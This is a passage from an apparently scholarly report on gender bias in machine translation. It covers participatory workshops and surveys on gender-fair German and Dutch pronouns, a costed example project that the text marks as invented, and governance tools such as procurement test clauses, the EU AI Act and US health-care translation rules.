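Non-technical measures can also fail on their own. The European Commission's expert group, whose advice the English–German experiment tested, wrote that bias in any dataset "needs to be addressed prior to training". In June 2019, the British government advised system designers to use only fair and equitable datasets. Both recommendations covered AI in general and sound reasonable.

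In the experiment, all three attempts to balance the data before training lowered translation quality, and a short round of extra training afterwards worked far better. The guidance failed for two reasons specific to translation. Every change to the English requires a matching change to the German, and balanced English can still be paired with masculine German. Someone who thinks of a dataset as a list of people with a column for gender would not foresee either problem.

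The experiment is limited evidence against the guidance. The researchers tested only three automatic methods, and a better one might succeed. The European wording is also loose, so documenting a bias could arguably count as "addressing" it. But a developer who complied with the ethics guideline by taking it literally and deleting the unbalanced sentences would have built a system that worked worse for women.

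*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) uses the term "ethical solutionism" for the hope that principles and ethical practices will solve such problems. It argues that ethics principles can't guarantee ethical technology, just as mathematical definitions can't guarantee fair algorithms. In this case, the drafters could have specified the result they wanted, such as equal accuracy for women and men when the source states their gender, and let developers work out at which stage of training to achieve it.

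## Bringing linguists, translators, social scientists and users into development

The experts who advised developers to deal with bias before training did not foresee how translation data behaves. Engineers, in turn, lack the linguistic knowledge to choose a German title for a non-binary professor. Güven, Nápoles and colleagues write in *AI in Support of Diversity and Inclusion* (2025) that publications on gender bias often combine advanced technology with a poor understanding of gender across languages, or the reverse. This is an impression, not a count, but it comes from a passage by Vanmassenhove, who has worked on the problem for years.

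### What each group contributes

Suppose a university wants a German version of its English website, which includes the lines "Alex Novak is a professor of physics. They joined the university in 2019."

A linguist can list the gendered, inclusive and neutral forms a language offers. German has the masculine "Professor", the feminine "Professorin" and the inclusive "Professor\*in". Some writers use the neutral ending -ens, taken from the middle of "Mensch" (human being), so a reader is a "Lesens". A linguist would notice that this ending looks like a German genitive and has no separate plural. Linguists can also write the rules for labelling these forms in a test set.

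Translators know what a form does in a particular text. They would notice that "Alex Novak lehrt Physik" (teaches physics), a gender-neutral wording that an engineer might accept, drops Alex's rank. They might suggest "hat eine Professur für Physik" (holds a professorship in physics) instead. Translators also expect a brief that states a text's purpose, where it will appear and who will read it. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that most MT users have no training in translation and may not realise that a brief matters. They cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators.

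Social scientists know how to choose participants, interview them and check that a question measures what the team wants to know. Alex knows which title is right and whether a wrong pronoun is worse than a clumsy sentence, and the website's readers know which forms they can understand.

Engineers know what technical problems an inclusive form will cause. An asterisk, for instance, turns text into italics in some technical formats, and a long form may not fit on a button. Engineers can say whether enough text exists to train a model on a form, or whether someone will have to write it.

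### The Vienna workshop

In participatory research, the people affected by a problem help set the questions and judge the answers. In autumn 2021, ten researchers tried this with MT at a three-day workshop in Vienna on gender-fair German, a term that covers both inclusive and neutral forms. Gromann, Lardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation*, explain that they had set out to build a gender-fair MT model but soon found that they had no training data and did not know which German forms the model should produce. Burtscher, Spiel and colleagues (2022), in *Es geht um Respekt, nicht um Technologie* ("It's about respect, not technology"), describe the same workshop in more detail.

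The organisers hoped for ten people from each of three groups. They got ten translators, six MT experts and five queer and non-binary people, although several participants belonged to more than one group. Everyone received a handout on gender-fair German beforehand, so the workshop could begin with discussion.

On the first day, mixed groups looked at faulty translations. For example, Google Translate and DeepL had both translated "their books" in "Did someone leave their books here?" as "seine Bücher" (his books). The organisers warned participants that the examples contained misgendering so that anyone could skip the exercise. Then each group met separately to imagine an ideal future. In a mixed session, the queer and non-binary participants, who most needed flexibility, would have been outnumbered three to one. The translators and MT experts wanted standards, with some flexibility, and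 a helpline for difficult cases. The queer and non-binary group wanted respect and "just to be able to exist", and did not want one form for everybody.

On the second day, mixed groups rewrote descriptions of characters such as Pippi Longstocking and the Little Mermaid in gender-fair German. "Meerjungfrau" (mermaid) contains the word for maiden, so it became "Meerwesen" (sea being). A program that looks only for masculine and feminine endings would miss words like "Meerjungfrau". Participants who already used gender-fair German found it easier to write a new text than to convert an old one, because gendered words are easy to overlook, and anyone building a rewriter will have the same difficulty.

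Each group then proposed a different strategy. One suggested moving in stages, from including women to including non-binary people and finally to neutral forms that reveal nobody's gender. Another preferred the ending -ens. A third preferred the Sylvain system, which adds a fourth grammatical gender to German with its own pronoun, "nin". The Sylvain system keeps more of the source text's information, but translating every singular "they" as "nin" would assign that fourth gender to people whose gender the writer had left open.

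When the organisers asked 20 participants for their general preference, ten chose inclusive forms and ten chose neutral ones. Most of the voters were there as translators or MT experts, so the vote is a poor guide to what non-binary people want. It does show that three days of friendly discussion did not produce agreement. "One size fails all" became the workshop's catchphrase, and the participants' main recommendation was a system that lets users choose the form.

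They also agreed on criteria for comparing forms, such as whether people can read and pronounce them and whether they might reveal someone's gender against their will. In the last session, each group said what it needed from the others. Translators asked for a short reference sheet and official guidelines they could show clients. MT experts asked for sample texts. The queer and non-binary participants asked for continued contact, because they often felt they had to plead for inclusion.

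The workshop therefore produced requirements but no system. Gromann and colleagues offer its plan as a blueprint for other languages. They advise having one organiser observe each group and step in if discussion stalls, and projecting the notes on a screen so that participants can correct them at once.

### What people want done with their pronouns

The disagreement was not peculiar to Vienna. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, surveyed people through groups such as Queer in AI and Transgender Network Switzerland, after a trial survey with 149 participants. In the main survey, in the summer of 2022, 44 people took part (the introduction gives the number as 49). They said how they would like a translation to treat their own or their friends' pronouns. The four options came from informal conversations with people affected:

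- avoid pronouns
- copy the original pronoun unchanged
- use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity
- list several pronouns

Respondents could choose more than one option or add their own. A matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus, and many favoured solutions that do not express gender. German speakers also translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy". Some repeated Liam's name, while others wrote "die Person" (the person), used the neopronoun "dey", or reworded the sentence so that it needed no pronoun.

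The responses show that non-binary people's preferences differ, but a sample of 44 volunteers can't show how common each preference is. Some respondents used "they" in English but gave only a gendered pronoun in their native language. A system that replaced each English pronoun with its German equivalent would use the wrong pronoun for these people, even with a perfect dictionary.

The commercial systems of the time were far from offering such choices. Lauscher and colleagues had native speakers judge translations by Bing, DeepL and Google Translate from English into five languages. The speakers judged only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" to be grammatical. The systems translated the neutral Danish pronoun "hen" into English as "he" in about 72% of cases and never as "they".

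When users know which pronouns the people in a text use, Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting the users decide. When nobody can choose, they suggest wording that avoids gender, because it is less likely to misgender someone. This gives developers a default, which the Vienna workshop had left for later. The main objection is that avoiding pronouns can make non-binary people invisible. In a film with a non-binary character, for example, a translator who rewords the dialogue to avoid every "they" removes a detail the scriptwriter included on purpose.

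### What viewers think of Dutch pronouns

Joke Daems, Cynthia Van Hee and Alicia Van Muylem studied the case of Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education* who uses "they", in a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*. Dutch has no settled equivalent of this pronoun, but the main candidates are "die", which otherwise means "that" or "who", and "hen", which otherwise means "them".

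Over two seasons, the English dialogue uses "they" for Cal as the subject of a sentence 19 times. Netflix's translators wrote "hen" 12 times and "die" 4 times, and avoided the pronoun 3 times. The MT system ModernMT used a plural pronoun all 19 times, as if Cal were several people. Ghosh and Chatterjee describe GPT-3 making the same mistake when translating "they" into Bengali.

In May 2025, the researchers showed people a 90-second clip with one of three sets of subtitles, which differed only in the pronoun for Cal. They also asked what people thought of each pronoun in general, and kept 77 of the 124 responses. On the general question, people rated "die" highest and the plural "zij" lowest. Both "die" and "hen" scored significantly higher than the plural but did not differ significantly from each other.

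The reactions to the clip were less clear. The researchers analysed only the 46 people who correctly remembered both the English and Dutch pronouns, and found no significant difference between the three versions. "Die" again had the highest average scores, but the groups had only 13, 23 and 10 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Excluding people who forgot a pronoun may also have distorted the comparison. Among those who remembered the English pronoun, 23 of the 24 who had seen "hen" recalled it, compared with 13 of 19 for "die". Viewers may forget a pronoun because it reads smoothly, in which case the researchers excluded some of the people for whom "die" had worked best.

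The answers also depended on who took part. Daems and colleagues recruited through their own networks, and 54 of the 77 respondents were under 36. Older respondents rated "hen" slightly above the other two pronouns. Attitudes to gender-fair language and to non-binary people predicted the ratings better than age or gender did, so a team could get a different ranking by advertising its survey somewhere else. At most eight respondents were non-binary. The study therefore measures what an audience will accept. A subtitling company would still have to decide how to weigh the audience's views against those of people like Cal.

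### Testing translations in use

Carpuat and colleagues propose a way of working that makes such tests a routine part of development. Their paper grew out of discussions between specialists in MT, translation studies and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). They argue that MT researchers have powerful methods but pay less attention to users, while researchers in the other two fields study users closely, but mostly with finished products they cannot change.

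One account describes a cycle that begins with a study of what people need. Users then try existing tools and help design a better one, and developers test each new version with users before building the next. SignON, a project on translation between sign languages and spoken languages, worked in a similar way. Güven and colleagues report that its developers used users' comments in each round and told users what had changed. In related work, deaf signers made videos in Flemish Sign Language for a deaf audience, which gave researchers more natural material to test their models on.

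Tests with users can disprove assumptions that seem safe. Many people check a translation by translating it back into their own language. In one experiment that Carpuat and colleagues cite, seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their text without improving it. Back-translation can, for instance, hide a gender added in translation. If "the doctor" becomes the masculine "der Arzt" in German, it comes back as "the doctor", and the user sees nothing wrong.

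Doctors made better use of machine translation when software estimated the quality of each translation. But the software missed the errors with the most serious clinical consequences, which a developer who measured only the average benefit would not have noticed.

In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) show what careful sampling and measurement can add. They tested the translation of spoken English into Portuguese by having people act out requests, such as describing symptoms to a pharmacist. An English speaker recorded the request. A Portuguese speaker read the translation and answered questions about it, and a bilingual person marked the answers. The English speaker rated the translation before and after learning which answers were wrong.

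The researchers set the group sizes in advance at 30 speakers for each combination of two genders and three backgrounds: white Americans, Black Americans and native speakers of Hindi. They checked statistically that their questions about satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation measured a single underlying opinion before averaging the answers. The final data covered 174 speakers and 1,738 requests. The speakers found only about half of the translations usable. The share of comprehension questions answered correctly predicted their ratings much better than standard quality scores did.

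The study is limited because the speakers were acting and it recruited only men and women. But a team working on gender could still borrow the design by asking the Portuguese reader whether the doctor is a man or a woman, or whether the text leaves this unclear.

### A worked project

Suppose the university with Alex Novak's page has 1,500 staff pages in English, averaging 300 words each, and wants a system that translates them into German. Everything in this example is invented, including the hours.

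The team has a head of web communications, two engineers, a linguist, two translators and a social scientist. A paid panel of eight staff members and outside readers advises the team. The panel includes women, men, non-binary people and learners of German.

| Stage | Who decides | What the team produces | What sends it back | People and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief | Head of communications | Purpose, readers, bias statement, rule for disagreements | Human translation would be cheaper | Six people, 5 each: **30** |
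| 2. Needs | Social scientist | Each person's preferred form, ranked list of errors | An affected group is missing from the interviews | Social scientist 70, interviewees 20, staff survey 50: **140** |
| 3. Forms | Linguist and translators | Dated style guide, 300 test sentences | Two people label over 5% of a sample differently | Linguist 60, translators 60, panel 24, engineer 6: **150** |
| 4. Prototype | Engineers | Working system, list of forms it can't handle | A form in the guide fails too often | Engineers 200, linguist 20: **220** |
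| 5. Test | Social scientist, with the panel | Error counts, correction times, panel's comments | Any page contradicts a stated preference | Translators 80, social scientist 30, panel 16, engineers 24: **150** |
| 6. Release and first year | Head of communications | Published pages with a correction link, yearly review | Several complaints have the same cause | Engineer 20, linguist 12, head 10, panel 8: **50** |

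The total is 740 hours. At a flat €40 an hour, the project costs €29,600.

When drafting the brief, the team first checks whether it should build anything. At €0.09 a word, the price Savoldi and colleagues assumed in their post-editing study, translators would charge €40,500 for the 450,000 words. The system is cheaper, particularly if the pages change often. A university with 500 pages would pay only €13,500 and should probably hire translators. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the system's running costs and translators' work in finding out which forms people want.

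The team also agrees on how to settle disputes. On a page about one person, the translators use the form that person chooses, and they follow the style guide for everyone else. If the translators and the panel still disagree about the guide after two meetings, the head of communications decides, writes down the reasons and sets a date for a review.

**Needs.** In a survey that takes about two minutes, staff choose the German title and pronoun they want the university to use for them. The survey has no question about gender, so nobody has to reveal more than that choice. Alex chooses "Professor\*in" and no pronoun. In the 20 interviews, several women say they want "Professorin" to be visible, and learners of German say asterisks confuse them. If no non-binary person has agreed to an interview, the social scientist changes how participants are recruited before the team continues, for example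 by letting people answer in writing.

Alex's page uses the form Alex chose, even though the learners find it difficult. For people whose preference is unknown, the linguist and translators choose neutral wording, such as "hat eine Professur". They write 300 test sentences with acceptable translations, and independently label a sample of machine translations to check whether the guide is clear. An engineer joins them for six hours and discovers that the website turns text between two asterisks into italics. Fixing this at this stage takes a small change to the website's settings.

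The engineers build the prototype on an existing LLM. The prompt contains the style guide, a few examples and the person's preferred form, and a separate program flags words that contradict the preference. The system writes "Professor\*in" correctly as a subject but fails in 12 of 50 sentences that need the genitive, where the masculine noun takes an ending that the feminine one doesn't. The engineers estimate that a reliable fix would take 80 hours. They share this estimate with the linguist and translators, who decide to reword such sentences instead. The engineers could have made that choice alone, but they might not have noticed if the new wording sounded odd.

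To test the system, the social scientist reuses the design of the post-editing experiment with 60 biographies. The system translates each biography twice, once with feminine and once with masculine preferences, and the team compares errors and correction times. Panel members read a selection of the translations and say what they would object to if the text were about them.

Even if none of the 120 translations contradicts a preference, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.5%, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. Across 1,500 pages, that would mean about 37 people with a wrong title or pronoun.

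After release, each page has a correction link. One complaint leads to a correction on that page. If ten people complain about the same neutral phrase, the linguist and translators revise the guide.

### How joint work goes wrong

Calling in experts after the design is fixed wastes their time. If the engineers had built the staff database first, with a gender field that accepted only "m" or "f", it could not have stored the survey answers. The same problem arose in the making of a book about intersex people's experiences, which the intersex activist Tinou Ponzer described at a panel discussion after the Vienna workshop. The professional translators did not know enough about the subject, so the editors had to correct the translations heavily afterwards. Another panellist said that translation companies already have a suitable process, called cultural review, in which someone checks specialised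 terms in context, but they had not yet applied it to gender-fair language.

A few people can also end up speaking for a whole group. Burtscher and colleagues report that few queer and non-binary people came to their workshop and that all the participants and organisers were white. They do not know whether people stayed away because they distrusted the organisers, did not have time or feared being treated as tokens. A small group can miss an objection by chance. If 30% of non-binary people dislike a form, a random group of five non-binary people has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of including nobody who dislikes it. With ten people, the chance falls to about 3%. Real panels are not random, so their members may agree with each other more than the wider group would.

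Those who do come often take on work that nobody planned or paid for. At the workshop, marginalised participants had to explain several times why others should refer to them respectfully. They also reassured translators and MT experts who feared a public backlash if they got something wrong. Gromann and colleagues thank participants for taking three days off their working week but do not mention payment. Lauscher and colleagues paid the native speakers who judged their translations €15 an hour. In the invented project, paying the panel members and interviewees for 68 hours of work costs €2,720, or about 9% of the budget. Leaving them unpaid would save little and probably exclude people who can't afford to volunteer.

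Burtscher and colleagues suggest giving affected people a separate space to work in, where they don't have to keep educating everyone else. A longer lead time might also have helped the organisers build trust.

Even a well-run discussion can produce findings that engineers can't use. "Respect" is a reasonable demand, but a programmer can't test for it. Someone has to turn it into a testable requirement, such as "never use a gendered title for a person who has asked for a neutral one", and then check with the people who made the demand that this is what they meant. The workshop's criteria include readability, ease of pronunciation and not revealing anyone's gender, but the participants did not rank them, so a developer can't tell which should take priority when they conflict.

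Disagreement does the most damage when there is no rule for settling it. The workshop proposed a system that lets users choose, but as Gromann and colleagues acknowledge, such a system still needs a default. Without an agreed rule, whoever writes the code tends to choose that default. The invented project's rule also has a drawback, because it lets a manager who may know little about German or gender make the final decision. But everyone knows in advance who will decide, and critics can challenge the written reasons.

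### Whether mixed teams build better systems

Gromann and colleagues, like Carpuat and colleagues, argue for collaboration based on what each field knows. This is plausible, but neither group reports comparing systems built by mixed teams with systems built by engineers alone, so their argument doesn't show how much collaboration improves the translations.

A fair comparison could give several pairs of teams the same starting model and the same 740 hours. In each pair, one team would spend all its hours on engineering and the other would divide them as in the worked project. Testers who did not know which team had built which system would count errors and time the corrections, and the people described in the texts would say which translation they preferred. Choosing the standard would be difficult, because a mixed team would have an unfair advantage if the test used its own style guide. The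 testers would therefore need to report sentences with a stated gender separately, since both teams should agree on the correct answer there.

The indirect evidence that involving these groups helps is mixed. Comprehension questions, interviews and correction times have all revealed problems that standard scores miss. But engineers can learn to use these methods, and many of the researchers behind them work in language technology. When the source text gives a person's gender, technical work can achieve a lot without their involvement, as Saunders and Byrne's fine-tuning did.

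Expertise from outside engineering seems most valuable when the source is ambiguous or the person is non-binary, because the team then has to find out which forms people want and will accept. Some teams can use existing research. For example, a small company that subtitles films in Dutch can start from the study of Cal's pronouns, which gives it good reason to avoid the plural, and spend its budget on asking a few non-binary Dutch speakers whether they prefer "die" or "hen".

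## Assigning responsibility through company rules, purchasing and law

A subtitling company can decide which Dutch pronoun to use and still publish the wrong one if nobody has to check the subtitles. Governance means the rules on who must check a system, who may release it, who hears complaints and who pays for errors. A company can adopt these rules itself, a customer can write them into a contract, and lawmakers can require them.

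### Rules inside the company

A company can start by naming one person who is responsible for gender errors. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign four responsibilities for a risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. That part of the code covers large-scale dangers from the most powerful models, but a translation company could divide responsibility for gender errors in the same way. A product manager would own the risk, a linguist would run the tests, an auditor from outside the product team would check that the tests took place, and a board member would oversee the arrangement.

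The code also requires developers to provide staff, money, information and computing power for this work. Without these resources, the people assigned the work are responsible for it in name only. A product manager also needs the authority to delay a release so that problems can be fixed beforehand.

Before each release, the linguist tests the system against limits that the company set in advance. For example, the company might allow the system to misgender at most 2% of women and 2% of men whose gender is clear in the source. Women and men need separate limits because a system that misgenders 4% of women and no men would pass a 2% limit on the average. The test means little if developers train the system on the test sentences or a manager raises the limits just before a launch. To prevent this, the company can keep some of the sentences from its developers and require the auditor's written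 agreement to any change in the limits.

A system that has passed the test once can fail it after an update. Further tuning can improve translations overall but weaken control of gender, as happened with Llama 3.1, so the test should be repeated even when general quality rises. A company that builds on another firm's LLM may not know when the model changes, so it should also test on a fixed schedule. Comparing each version only with the previous one hides a slow decline. If each update is allowed to raise the error rate by half a percentage point, eight updates could raise it from 2% to 6% without any of them failing the test.

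People also need a way to report errors, even if they aren't customers. Whoever receives a report should get the published page corrected first and then find out whether the system will repeat the mistake. Reporting doesn't work if staff close every report by replying that the masculine is grammatically correct. Managers may also wrongly take a low number of complaints as good news. If only one in 50 misgendered people complains, six complaints mean that 300 people were misgendered.

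Finally, the company records which standard it chose, who chose it, what others objected to, how the system scored and when someone will review the choice. Staff can easily write such a record afterwards to justify what they have already done. An auditor can catch this by comparing the dates of ten past releases with the dates of their records.

### A purchasing clause

Customers can demand some of these checks. Suppose the university with the 1,500 staff pages is a public body and decides to buy a translation service from English into German instead of building one. Its contract might include this clause:

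> Before accepting the service, the university will test it on 1,500 English passages that the supplier has not seen. The correct German form is feminine in 500 passages and masculine in another 500. In the remaining 500, the university's style guide of 1 October 2026 or a person's stated preference requires neutral or inclusive wording. The service passes if it uses a wrong form in no more than 10 passages in each group. Two translators will mark the results independently, and a third will settle disagreements. The supplier will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model. The university may repeat the test with new passages and keep the earlier version until the new one passes. The supplier will correct a reported error within five working days at its own expense. If the service fails a repeated test, the supplier will also pay translators to check every page translated since the service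 last passed.

The clause avoids the word "unbiased", which a supplier could interpret as it liked. A service that always used the masculine would pass in one group and fail badly in the other two. The university has also set out how to handle ambiguous sources in a dated style guide, rather than leaving that choice to the supplier.

Ten errors in 500 passages is a rate of 2%, but chance affects the rate measured in any sample. The table shows how likely a service is to pass in one group, depending on its true error rate.

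| True error rate | Chance of passing in one group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 11% |
| 4% | 1% |

A supplier therefore needs a true error rate of about 1% to be fairly sure of passing. A smaller test is less reliable. With 100 passages per group and two errors allowed, a service with a true error rate of 4% would pass 23% of the time.

The test would cost the university €4,000, or 100 hours of work at the €40 an hour assumed earlier, if writing a passage takes three minutes and each of two translators needs 30 seconds to mark it. That is about a tenth of the €40,500 that human translation of the pages would cost. A village council with 20 pages can't justify that expense, but several public bodies could share one set of passages, as long as they keep it from suppliers.

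A bigger weakness of the clause is that a large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for one university. Buying together would help with this too. The promise to keep an earlier version may be particularly hard to obtain, because online services retire old models. The clause also protects people only if someone at the university has time to run the test.

The university should also consider how it pays the post-editors who correct the output. If it pays them by the word, they aren't paid for the extra work on feminine texts. Paying by the hour moves that cost to the university, which chose the system.

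### The EU AI Act's duty to examine data

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on developers whether or not their customers ask for them. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it calls high-risk, such as systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that Article 10 of the Act requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop systems and put them on the market) to check whether their training, validation and testing data meet certain quality criteria. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to correct them. A count of "Arzt" and "Ärztin" could form part of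 such an examination, but the Act sets no acceptable ratio between the two words. It also doesn't prescribe a technical remedy, which is sensible given how badly the advice to debias all data before training worked for translation.

Article 10 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. In general, a type of system already on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly.

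The same regulation added Article 4a, which lets more organisations use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Sensitive data means the "special categories" of EU data protection law, such as health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, although a record that someone is transgender may reveal something about their health. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. Article 4a also allows providers of other AI systems to do so, as well as deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally.

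An organisation may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must restrict access to the data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it after correcting the bias. The law firm Cooley points out that the original proposal for the amendment had a looser test and that lawmakers restored "strict necessity".

Most tests of translated text would not meet these conditions, and don't need to, because sentences about invented people work well. Article 4a is more relevant to speech. To test whether a voice detector like HGAST's fails for transgender speakers, a company needs to know which speakers are transgender, and artificial voices may be a poor substitute. But the ban on sharing means the company can't simply send the recordings to an outside auditor. Explicit consent from volunteers is another legal route. Article 4a states that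 it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

### Why most machine translation escapes the high-risk rules

The Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that this list is exhaustive. Translation as such is not on it, so a service that translates staff pages, film subtitles or restaurant reviews has no duty under Article 10. The Act does not cover models developed and used only for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

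Machine translation can still be part of a listed use, for example when a migration authority translates documents in an asylum case. But Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk, including those that only prepare for an assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" as an example of such preparation (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*).

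The exemption is not available for a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically using their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to Cooley, lawmakers kept it in a simpler form.

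The draft guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A translation function remains exempt only if it is separable from the other systems and doesn't contribute to such output. The table applies these principles to three invented cases.

| Use of machine translation | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A university translates its staff pages | Not a listed use, so no Article 10 duty |
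| A migration authority translates documents so that staff can sort them into files | Probably exempt as preparatory, but the provider must document and register it |
| A migration authority uses a tool that translates an asylum seeker's statement and rates its credibility | Probably high-risk as a whole |

A translation that a caseworker reads before deciding falls between the second and third cases. Gender errors in it can significantly affect the decision, despite the assumption in Recital 53 that the output of a preparatory task has very little impact on the assessment that follows. If a woman seeks asylum because of her relationship with another woman, a translation that makes her partner a man could remove the basis of her claim or make her seem to contradict herself. In 2024, four leading systems translated a girl's partner as male.

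Under the draft guidelines, the provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check each translation, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Duties that do reach translation systems

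Article 4, as amended in 2026, also covers ordinary MT. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account the people on whom they use a system, but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A university could comply partly by teaching its web editors that translation systems tend to use masculine forms for people whose gender is unknown. This would be cheap and useful, but training that staff skip through without reading might also meet the requirement.

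Under Article 53, companies that release general-purpose models, including the LLMs that many people now use for translation, must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers matters such as the public datasets and main websites used. It doesn't require developers to report how much of the text women wrote or how often each gendered form occurs.

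A buyer can still learn something from the summary. If it names Europarl, for instance, the buyer can look up how few of the sentences in that corpus were spoken by women. A system built only for translation is probably not a general-purpose model, since it performs one kind of task. Its developer therefore may not have to publish even a summary, in which case the EU rules give a buyer more information about an LLM than about a specialised translation system with the same masculine default.

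### Human review in American health care

A United States rule deals directly with machine translation. It applies to health programmes that receive money from the federal health department and to some others, such as the exchanges on which people buy health insurance, according to the American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access*. The wording, as of 20 July 2026, is in *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

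A "qualified human translator" must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A hospital therefore needs a reviewer for a machine-translated consent form, but probably not for a cafeteria menu.

When the health department proposed the rule in 2022, it explained that it had reviewed the research and that every study found error rates too high for real use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies predate today's LLMs, but the argument that a wrong translation can have serious consequences doesn't depend on them.

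The rule requires language services to be accurate, so although it doesn't mention gender, a reviewer should correct a letter that calls a female patient "he". But the reviewer can't use accuracy to decide how to translate "your doctor" into Spanish when the doctor's gender is unknown. The hospital needs a style guide for that, as the university did.

The timing of review is another weak point. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* reports that HHS expects review "as soon as practicable". A hospital might take this to mean it can hand out a translation and have it reviewed later, when the patient may already have acted on it.

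Rules can also require a review that nobody properly carries out. Dynamic Language, a company that sells translation services, claims that most organisations can't tell from their records which translations a person has reviewed. It has an interest in presenting this as a problem and gives no figures, but a hospital can easily check its own records. Time stamps would help show whether reviewers had enough time to check the translations. In the post-editing experiment, correcting the feminine versions took about 35 seconds per sentence, so someone who approved 250 sentences in ten minutes can't have compared many of them with the original.

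### The federal order on neutral AI

The American government has also used its purchasing power to address bias, but it defines bias differently. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. One of its examples of bias is an LLM that told a user not to misgender anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

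The order covers LLMs, so it doesn't clearly apply to conventional NMT systems, and it gives no rule for translating gender. Translating "she" as feminine is accurate and should count as truth-seeking by any definition. It is less clear whether neutral wording for people of unknown gender complies. If an agency's staff request it in a prompt, the exception for users' requests seems to apply. A supplier that makes it the hidden default takes a greater risk, although a hidden masculine default is also a choice.

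The order requires contracts to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model doesn't comply. The university's clause also makes the supplier pay for failure, but it defines failure with test sentences and a numerical threshold. A supplier can run that test before signing, but it has no comparable way to find out whether an official will consider a German gender asterisk ideological.

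### Standards and the UN Women appeal

Technical standards could give developers the detail that laws leave out. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a "harmonised" European standard, its system is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

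Existing international standards on bias fit translation poorly. ISO/IEC TR 24027, from 2021, describes sources of unwanted bias in AI and ways to measure it, but as a technical report it contains no requirements that a buyer could hold a supplier to. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (estimating numbers). It would suit HGAST's detector, which sorts voices by gender, better than a system that writes German sentences. A buyer who asks only for "compliance with ISO standards on bias" may therefore get a certificate that has little to do with the translations.

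In *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI*, Hunt (2026) reports that the United Nations agency for gender equality wants the rights and experiences of women and girls to shape "every stage of the AI lifecycle". Bias can enter machine translation at many stages, but a developer can't test a system against such a general appeal, and a government can endorse it without spending anything. Like the request for "respect" at the Vienna workshop, it needs to be turned into a specific requirement. For a translation supplier, this could be a duty to publish separate error rates for women and men with every release.

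### Whether the rules should be binding

The main argument for binding rules is that a supplier loses little when its system misgenders people who aren't its customers. Competition can make this worse, because a supplier that pays for testing has higher costs than one that doesn't, whereas a legal duty would apply to both. Voluntary documentation has also left large gaps. A university that can't persuade a large supplier to accept its contract clause could rely on the law instead.

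Opponents of mandatory testing point to the cost, and the history of the AI Act supports them. Lawmakers acknowledged in the 2026 amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected. In translation, the cost grows quickly with the number of languages. A service that covers 100 languages offers 9,900 directions of translation (100 × 99), so testing each one separately at €4,000 would cost €39.6 million. A supplier might respond by dropping rarely used languages, leaving their speakers with no translation at all. A rule could reduce this danger by requiring tests only for the most used directions and for sensitive uses such as asylum and health care, but speakers of small languages would then get less protection.

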